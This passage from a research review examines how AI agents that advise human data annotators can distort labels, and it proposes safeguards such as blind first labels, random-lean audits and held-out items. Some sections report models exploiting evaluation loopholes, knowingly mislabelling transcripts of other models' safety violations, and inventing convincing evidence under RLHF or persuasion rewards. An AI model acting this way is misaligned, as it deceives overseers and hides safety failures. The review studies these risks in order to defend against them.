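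If annotators adopt an agent's mistakes for 100 labels in a 1,000-item test, a model that makes exactly those mistakes will score 100%, beating a model that answers every item correctly and scores 90%. The effect was milder in the New York experiment, where GPT-4's score rose sharply once the annotators had seen its suggestions.

Some published tests already use labels from language models as correct answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) chose an older test of AI judges over its successor because language models had supplied the correct answers for several categories of the newer one. With the newer test, judges from the same model families would have been graded against answers from related models.

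This circularity is harder to notice when the same labels are used for both training and testing. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, built seven datasets of 1,500 items and had five professional annotators label each item without seeing one another's labels. On each dataset, they used 200 items to tune an automatic labelling system and 1,000 to test it. The system's label counts as correct if at least two of the five annotators chose it, so both labels are acceptable on an item that splits 3 to 2. If one agent had talked all five annotators into the same label on such an item, the other label would have counted as an error. The system would have learned the agent's preference from the 200 tuning items and been marked correct for following it on the 1,000 test items.

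Before the main round of that project, the researchers collected the annotators' questions about the guidelines, gave everyone the same answers and revised the document. Shared answers also make labels more alike, but in this case the people responsible for the definition had decided what it should say. An agent that fills a gap in the definition by itself produces the same uniformity without anyone having made that decision.

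Human labels matter more because other kinds of testing are becoming less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

### Five annotators and one agent

Shared mistakes can make a project's labels worse even when every annotator gets better. Suppose five annotators answer yes-or-no items, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least three are right is:

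10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

If five annotators work independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If they all copy one agent that is right 80% of the time, each annotator becomes ten points more accurate. But the majority vote is now right only 80% of the time, because all five votes are the agent's answer.

The result would reverse if the agent were right more than 84% of the time, because it would then raise the majority's accuracy. The 80% agent would also raise it if there were only three annotators, since a majority of three is right 78% of the time. It would do the same on a harder task where each annotator is right 65% of the time, since a majority of five would then be right only 76% of the time. And if annotators mostly get an item wrong on their own, as happened with some "lived in" sentences, they lose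 little accuracy by following the agent.

How readily annotators change their minds also matters. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting false headlines. People adopted an AI system's answer only 34% of the time when it correctly disagreed with them, and gave up their own correct answer 20% of the time when it wrongly disagreed. The analysts in Anthropic's trial were much easier to sway, as the agent's lean determined about 72% of their choices.

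The table applies different responses to the same five annotators and agent. It assumes that the agent's errors are unrelated to the annotators' errors.

| How annotators respond to the agent | One annotator is right | Majority of five is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore it | 70% | 84% |
| Switch at the rates Berger and colleagues found | 75% | 88% |
| Copy it on half of the items | 75% | 83% |
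| Copy it on 72% of the items | 77% | 81% |
| Always copy it | 80% | 80% |

The annotators in the second and third rows are equally accurate, but the accuracy of their majority answers differs by five points. People who copy half the time adopt wrong answers as readily as right ones. Those in Berger and colleagues' data switched less often and were somewhat better at choosing when to switch. So an agent can help a group of annotators a good deal if they mostly keep their own views. Measuring only individual accuracy would lead a project's staff to the opposite conclusion, because annotators who always copy score highest.

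Losing the information in annotators' disagreements may be worse than losing four points of accuracy. When annotators vote independently, close votes show which labels to doubt. In the example, 44% of items split 3 to 2, and those items contain 81% of the majority's errors, so an expert who reviewed only those items would find most of the mistakes. Once everyone copies the agent, every label is unanimous, a fifth of the labels are wrong, and the expert can't use the votes to find the errors.

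### How far do AI systems share mistakes?

A project might hope to avoid this by giving its annotators different agents. But Kohli's results suggest that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For 1,000 items, Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

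effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *ρ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Its majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent judges with the same error rates. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

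Pairs of models from different families were almost as strongly correlated (0.39) as pairs from the same family (0.44). Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. When agents give annotators reasons, those reasons may therefore be wrong in the same way whichever company's model supplies them.

Groups of ten human labels were worth between four and nearly six independent votes on Kohli's three datasets, about twice as many as the models' labels. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the correct answer was defined as the one most people gave, but it is still a useful measure of what a project could lose by using models instead. In an extreme case, *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, found a correlation of 0.96 among three signals, which made them worth 1.03 independent votes together.

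All of these figures describe votes by models. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) offers a small example with people who had read a model's opinion. Four people who were given the same AI-written critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, who had written their own critiques, had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper proves very little, but here an editor who saw only the later ratings would not know that the paper had divided its original reviewers.

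### What AI help does for people who rate AI output

People already struggle to judge what models write, so developers have tried for some years to help raters. An early example is CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to point out errors in computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared it with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT caught more of the bugs, and raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring bugs. It also found hundreds of errors in training data that raters had marked "flawless".

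CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who started from its critiques removed many of its comments. Together, the contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, while reporting fewer nonexistent ones.

CriticGPT was trained on human ratings, which could have taught it to write critiques that merely sounded good. To guard against this, OpenAI had contractors insert bugs into most of the code, so raters knew of at least one real fault that a good critique should mention. Annotation agents rarely have such a check, because nobody can set the right answer in advance for a question that the codebook leaves open.

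*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Google DeepMind, examines what kind of help to give. It compares people with an AI rater on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI rater searched the web for evidence on whether each sentence was accurate. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that matched.

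| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with unaided people on the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people who saw the AI rater's evidence | 91.3% |

People helped because they were more accurate than the AI rater on the 280 sentences where it was unsure. Their majority vote was right 71% of the time, compared with 61% for the AI rater. The researchers picked the cut-off that worked best on these same sentences, so the 89.3% is slightly too high. The improvement in the last step is also less certain than it looks, because people from earlier rounds could join the final one and practice may explain some of it.

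A cleaner comparison tested ten versions of the task side by side. Only search results with quotations from the sources, shown without a verdict or reasoning, clearly raised accuracy on the difficult sentences, from 69% to 73% for individual raters. Raters with this help did better than unaided raters when the AI rater's hidden verdict was right (79% compared with 71%) and no worse when it was wrong.

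Raters who also saw the AI rater's verdict and reasoning were right about 85% of the time when the AI rater was right. When the AI rater was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. An annotation agent could give help that is close to evidence, such as "Here is the sentence that mentions a home", or close to a verdict, such as "a home doesn't count, does it?"

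The benefit disappeared in a later round, when the raters had become much better at the task and one person working alone was right 83% of the time. The evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and seeing the AI rater's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than working alone. A project that tests its agent only once, with new annotators, could therefore keep using it after it has started to make them less accurate.

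### Does training on human feedback make wrong answers more convincing?

If raters approve answers that merely sound right, RLHF could train a model to sound right. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024. They had people judge a model's answers before and after training, with three minutes for each question about a long story and ten minutes for each programming problem. The training hardly improved the answers, but people approved more of the wrong ones:

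| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story questions, earlier human judgements of arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Story questions, chatbot users' general preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, two simple tests per program | 30% | 48% |

After training, the model invented more convincing evidence, and its programs were harder to read but often passed the few tests that people wrote for them.

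Later work has weakened this result considerably. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model did not receive the stories at all. Training could therefore teach the model to be persuasive but not to be correct.

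Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the second row of the table with full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer went up while correct answers went down. They did not repeat the human part of the study and tested only this setting. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, since human raters often lack the time to read everything.

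Both results fit the explanation that training rewards correct answers when the source of the ratings can tell them from wrong ones, and rewards persuasion when it can't. The outcome for an annotation project would then depend on whether its raters can judge the cases themselves. Raters who follow an agent on cases they can't judge are closer to a reward model without access to the story.

Rewarding persuasion directly has worse effects. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for shifting a listener's belief. On one test with a stubborn listener, a model's invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six. Rewarding an annotation agent whenever two annotators came to agree would create a similar incentive, because the agent could earn its reward by persuading one of them with a false argument.

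### When an agent has a stake in the label

The problems so far can arise from ordinary error alone, such as when an agent misunderstands a rule or shares a blind spot with the model under test. A different problem would arise if an agent knew the right label but worked against it because of what the label would be used for.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) describes simulations in which some models knowingly mislabelled transcripts of other models' behaviour to influence what would happen as a result. The researchers were looking for failures and selected their material accordingly, so the results do not show how common this is in ordinary work or which company's models are most prone to it. The models assigned the labels themselves, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether an agent would steer a human annotator for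 such a reason.

The usual accuracy figures can hide a motivated error. Suppose a project labels 1,000 transcripts, 50 of which show a model breaking a safety rule. If an agent mislabels a random 5% of the transcripts, it will miss two or three of the violations and wrongly flag about 48 harmless transcripts. An agent that labelled all 50 violations harmless and made no other mistakes would also be 95% accurate, but the model under test would appear never to break the rule.

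### The case for accepting help

Some researchers think the greater danger is leaving raters without help. As models take on harder tasks, fewer people can judge the results, and a label from someone who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one is of little use, even if it is independent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, treats AI assistance as a way to strengthen human raters. It also warns that raters who get a ready-made answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which would defeat the purpose of having them.

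Jain and colleagues' first results support the argument for helping annotators. If Google had relied on unaided people, even a majority vote would have left about one label in five wrong. The errors that CriticGPT found in "flawless" training data also support it. In every skill group that Berger and colleagues studied, people who got AI advice were more accurate than people who did not.

Berger and colleagues also provide the best evidence for having people and AI systems judge independently. They compared giving people AI advice with having a person and an AI system judge each case separately, with a second person settling disagreements. Using recombined existing judgements, they found that separate judging was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points on average. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so part of the gain came from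 extra work. It also let through more of the AI system's mistakes than advice did, but the system was right 77% of the time, so its correct answers had a larger effect on accuracy.

When the AI system explained its advice, the separate method did worse in three of 16 comparisons. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews. Unaided people were right just 51% of the time on that task, and independent judgement adds very little to a vote when it is no better than chance.

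Help from an AI can also add points that nobody would have raised, along with more mistakes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the best human reviewer for each paper, but their points were correct less often, by six to ten percentage points. Raters need to be able to check each point to benefit from such a list without also accepting its errors.

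The case for an agent's help is strongest when the annotator can check the facts it points to, such as an overlooked "not" in a sentence or a source that contradicts a claim. The case is weaker for preferences, on which people are the authority, and for questions the codebook doesn't settle. An agent may be more accurate than any annotator about the official guidelines, but it has no more accurate answer than they do if the project hasn't decided, for example, whether a warning makes a response less helpful.

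## How can a project keep the annotator's judgement independent?

A project can ask annotators to label each item before they talk to the agent, and keep a record of that first label even if they later change it. This takes little extra effort, and several other safeguards depend on it. Experiments outside annotation suggest that people reject wrong advice more often when something makes them stop and think first, but many still follow it. A project therefore also needs to measure how much its agent influences annotators' decisions.

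### A blind label first

A blind label, which the annotator gives before seeing anything from the agent, protects against deference. After reading an argument that "his home in London" proves nothing about where Litvinenko lived, an annotator can't easily tell what they would have thought without it.

In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) describe a project at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators judged what a short sentence reveals about its speaker, such as whether the speaker is an adult or a vegetarian. They worked on their own, before anyone considered a model's answer. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where annotator and model disagreed, and if a case remained unclear, the annotator's label stood. Without that default, frequent disagreements could gradually lead to the annotators' labels being replaced with the model's. Gao and colleagues chose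 this order because earlier studies had found that suggestions shape human labels, but they did not compare it with another order.

GPT-4o had some influence on their annotators, because it had helped experts expand the codebook. An annotator who applies a rule that came from a model is following the model even when labelling alone. Experts could guard against this by writing down how they would settle a rule before they read the agent's draft.

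A blind label adds little time to a conversation that already takes several minutes, but annotators need enough time to form their own judgement. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied when people could use a language model for an essay task. People who had to start without the model wrote better essays when they had more time, while those who had it from the start gained little from the extra time. When time was short, people who started alone may have got the model too late for it to help. Paying annotators by the item rewards speed, so it could undo much of the benefit of a blind label.

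### Making people think before they accept advice

Asking for a decision before showing advice is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they don't accept an answer automatically. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on AI advice with 199 crowdworkers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

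Some participants saw the system's suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, they had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

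When the system was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with forcing. People working alone still did much better on those questions, so forcing undid less than half of the damage from wrong advice.

Forcing also seems to have made people reject some good advice. A gain of 19 points on a quarter of the questions should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points, but overall accuracy rose by only one. This implies that accuracy fell by about five points on the questions where the system was right, although the averages are too imprecise to be sure. For an annotation project, forcing is therefore most worthwhile where the agent is often wrong.

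Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so a 30-second delay may protect people's judgement about as well as having them decide first. But a delay leaves no record of what the annotator originally thought, and a project needs that record to see how the agent changed their judgement.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked them slightly less (3.62 against 3.78), though that difference could be chance. Across the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A project that chooses its interface by asking annotators which they prefer may therefore end up with the one that protects their judgement least. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from the forcing designs.

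Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five studies, totalling 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. An annotation agent can meet that condition by pointing to a few words in a sentence, but not by summarising a long document that the annotator would have to reread to check the summary.

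### What the agent may say

A neutral agent asks questions without stating a view, to avoid persuading people. Its questions can still steer people towards one label, as Khadar and colleagues' agent showed. Asking what supports each label, with the labels in random order, would reduce this steering.

A strictly neutral agent can't correct a plain mistake. If an annotator has forgotten a rule, it makes sense for the agent to quote the codebook. Jain and colleagues' experiment supports this compromise, since quotations from sources helped raters, while an added verdict misled them when it was wrong. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which questions designed to make people reason about a model's answer helped them recognise flawed claims.

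The agent could instead argue for both labels. This addresses one-sided persuasion, which was the main problem in Anthropic's trial with random leans. Two arguments take longer to read and need to be equally convincing, which is hard to guarantee. The MicroTalk experiments suggest that a better-written argument can persuade people even when it is wrong. Presenting both arguments can also make a settled case, such as the Litvinenko sentence under the official guidelines, look open. The method therefore suits cases that the codebook leaves open. The evidence for it here is indirect, because Anthropic's trial never presented both arguments together.

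A read-back guards against misreading, but people often approve a wrong one. Requiring annotators to correct a wrong read-back before they continue could lead them to approve more mistakes if approving takes one click and correcting takes a paragraph, because Beck and colleagues found that people object less when objecting means extra work. Approving and correcting should therefore take the same effort. For example, the agent could show the rule it is about to record and ask the annotator to label two new sentences under it, whether or not they agree with the rule.

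*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) suggests another kind of question. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed a model's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Like a read-back, a plan lets people check whether the system has understood their request. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some did neither.

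Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Doing both exercises may have been no better, or even worse, so adding checks does not always help. As in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people's impressions did not match the results, since they considered the other exercise more helpful. An agent that has drafted the rule "a home in the city counts" could ask an expert to look for the assumptions behind it. The expert might then notice that the rule treats a rented holiday flat like a main home.

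### Catching people who copy the agent

A project can detect deference with gold items on which the agent deliberately argues for the wrong label, because an annotator who copies the agent will score zero on them. Ordinary gold items do not reveal deference. If the agent is right on 90% of them, the same annotator will score 90% and look excellent.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems, uses two measures to separate useful reliance from harmful reliance: how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the AI's right one, and how often people who start with a right answer keep it when the AI is wrong. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, the first rate was 34% and the second was 80%.

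Together they show when an agent is worth listening to. Suppose that annotators get 70% of yes-or-no items right on their own. At those rates, they would be right on 80% of the items where the agent is right and on 56% of the items where it is wrong:

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.80

0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56

The agent would raise accuracy only if it were right on more than about 58% of items. Most agents would be that accurate on easy items but might not be on difficult ones.

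These test items can also teach annotators when to resist the agent's advice, if they see the right answer afterwards. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people saw the right answer after each piece of advice and learned within a few rounds to rely on a model according to its accuracy. The paper notes that such feedback may be rare in ordinary life, but an annotation project can provide it wherever it has gold labels. Beck and colleagues' experiment suggests that merely encountering mistakes may not be enough.

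The method needs expert labels and briefly misleads annotators. They could also learn an incorrect rule from the wrong arguments, so the correction should come immediately and explain the argument's error.

### Keeping some items away from the agent

Blind labels show what a conversation changed on an item, but they don't show what an annotator has learned from earlier conversations. An annotator who has learned that a relation must be stated explicitly will apply that rule to the next sentence before the agent says anything. To detect this, a project can set aside a random share of its items for annotators who never use the agent. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* is an example to follow, since different people labelled the same quotes with and without suggestions.

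Suppose a project sets aside 1,000 of its 10,000 sentences. The separate annotators answer "yes" on 40% of these, and the agent's annotators answer "yes" on 46% of the other 9,000. The difference is six points, with a 95% interval of about three to nine. If people as well as sentences were assigned at random, the agent is probably shifting the labels. With only 100 sentences set aside, the margin of error would be about ten points in either direction and the same difference could easily be chance. (If only a few people label each set, the true uncertainty is larger in both cases.)

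The drawback is that these sentences do not benefit from any help the agent gives. That matters less if the project uses them as a test set for other AI systems, where independent labels are especially valuable.

### Keeping records and passing on disputes

For each item, a project should keep the first label, the conversation, the final label, and the versions of the model and codebook. If it saves only the final labels, nobody can tell whether five annotators agreed from the start or were split 3 to 2 before they used the agent. Written justifications can't replace these records, because people rarely mention the agent in them.

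Keeping records lets others find problems later, although it does not make the annotator's judgement more independent. Khadar and colleagues' results, for example, could be reanalysed only because the team had kept the first labels. Storing transcripts costs little, but reading them takes time. Transcripts can also reveal annotators' political or personal views, so a project should limit who can read them and tell annotators how long it will keep them.

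When annotators disagree about values, the agent should pass the dispute to people with the authority to decide what the label is for. Otherwise the agent could persuade every annotator to adopt a definition of an insult that the project never chose. Referral takes experts' time and delays the label. In the Duolingo project, annotators flagged borderline cases for their team to discuss, and recurring questions led to clearer guidelines.

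Flagging works only if annotators admit they are unsure, and AI advice seems to discourage this. In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), merely having access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but only slightly restored their willingness to say they did not know.

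An "unsure" button that appears after the conversation will therefore miss many doubtful items. The button should appear with the blind label, and any item an annotator marks as unsure should go to review, even if the annotator is certain by the end of the conversation.

### An audit with random leans

A project can measure its agent's influence directly by repeating the method of Anthropic's trial on its own items. It selects 200 contested items, such as sentences on which blind labels split and the codebook is silent. For a random 100 of them, the agent leans towards label A, and for the other 100 it leans towards B. Suppose the annotators then choose as follows:

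| Agent's lean | Choose A | Choose B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Towards A | 70 | 30 |
| Towards B | 45 | 55 |

The effect of the lean is 70% − 45% = 25 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance, is:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) = 0.068

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives about 12 to 38 points. The agent clearly has some influence, but 200 items are too few to show whether that influence is modest or large. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 1,500 items. The calculation also assumes the labels are independent, so the interval is too narrow if a handful of annotators supplied all of them.

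If no annotator chose a label just to defy the agent, the agent's lean determined about a quarter of these labels. The effect on the whole dataset depends on the share of items that are contested. Reversing the agent's lean on all contested items would change the overall share of A labels by half a percentage point if those items make up 2% of the dataset, and by five points if they make up 20%.

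The audit measures influence, not error, because a coin flip assigns the agent's lean regardless of which label is right. If the project later decides that all 200 items should be A, the agent helped whenever it leaned towards A and did harm whenever it leaned towards B. If the project decides on B, the helpful and harmful conversations swap, but the effect is still 25 points. An agent can also have a large influence and be right nearly every time, or have no influence and leave every mistake in place, so the project needs gold labels to measure error.

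The audit also does not show what annotators would have chosen alone. They could have chosen A on anywhere from 45% to 70% of the items. Their blind labels on the same items would show the actual figure.

Annotators should know before they start that they will be talking to an AI system, that it will sometimes argue for a randomly chosen label or a wrong one, and that this will not affect their pay. They don't need to know which items this applies to until afterwards, when they should get an explanation and a chance to change their labels. The warning may make people more careful than usual, which would hide some of the agent's influence. Giving the same warning during ordinary work solves this, because the audit then matches normal labelling conditions. The final dataset should leave out labels from conversations in which the agent argued for a randomly chosen label, and can use the blind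 labels instead.

In the European Union, part of this notice is a legal duty. Since 2 August 2026, with some exceptions, providers have had to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. Telling annotators about random leans goes beyond this duty and is a matter of research ethics.

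### A fair trial of dialogue

The audit can't show whether talking to an agent improves labels. A trial could, if it compared four groups whose members all start with a blind label:

| Group | After the blind label | What the comparison shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blind label only | Nothing | The starting point |
| Second look | Reread the item and write down a reason | Compared with blind labels: the effect of thinking again |
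| Neutral questioner | Answer an agent that states no view | Compared with a second look: the effect of the questions |
| Agent with a view | Discuss the item with an agent that favours a label | Compared with neutral questions: the effect of the view |

The second-look group should spend about as long on each item as the groups that talk to an agent. Otherwise, researchers won't be able to separate the effect of the questions from the effect of time. All groups should get the same items, with equal numbers of "expressed" and "not expressed" gold labels. Researchers should also compare the groups' blind labels, because people who expect to revise an answer may put less care into the first one.

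In the last group, researchers should flip a coin to choose which label the agent favours. The agent will then be right on about half of the gold items, and researchers can measure annotators' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. They can combine the two figures to estimate what an agent with any other accuracy would achieve. The trial can also include contested items, which would serve as an audit. At the end, everyone should label some new items alone to show whether the agent taught them anything, right or wrong.

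With about 1,000 labels per group, the whole trial would cost at most about $10,000 at the rate Khadar and colleagues paid.

A fair comparison also has to account for annotators' time. If a blind label takes one minute and a conversation adds eight, a project can collect nine blind labels in the time it takes to collect one label with a conversation. When annotators are right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority of nine is right 90% of the time. The conversation would have to raise one annotator's accuracy from 70% to more than 90% to be a better use of that time. Majority voting lowers accuracy, however, on items that most people get wrong. If annotators are right 44% of the time, as Khadar and colleagues' participants were on sentences that do not express the relation, the majority of nine is right only 36% of the time, so even a long conversation could be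 worthwhile.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on both labelling and overreliance, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include systems that score exams, sort job applications, assess creditworthiness or control safety functions in robot-assisted surgery.

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. Developers must manage these data properly, including their "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". They must state their assumptions about what the data measure, and look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Biases need particular attention where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, which could well describe a model whose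 suggestions shape the labels for its successor. The data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". If a high-risk system does not involve training a model, these rules apply only to its test data.

None of this requires blind labels or any other safeguard described above. A developer could still use first labels and items kept away from the agent as evidence of having looked for bias.

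The European Commission's *Article 14* covers people who oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The provider must enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the law describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output.

Suppose annotators discuss essays with an agent, and a company uses their labels to train a system that marks exams. Article 10 covers the labels, and Article 14 covers the teachers who later supervise the marking. Article 14 does not cover the annotators unless the annotation agent is itself a high-risk system, which it might be if the project also used it to manage workers, for example to decide which annotators get more work. Article 10 does not cover labels used to train a general chatbot unless the chatbot counts as a high-risk system.

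Awareness may also do little to prevent automation bias. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. The New York experiment supports that concern, since telling annotators that the tags came from AI hardly changed how often they accepted them.

As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the law, which include education, hiring and credit. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that have their own EU safety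 rules, such as machinery.

Developers also lack most of the technical standards that would explain how to comply. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.
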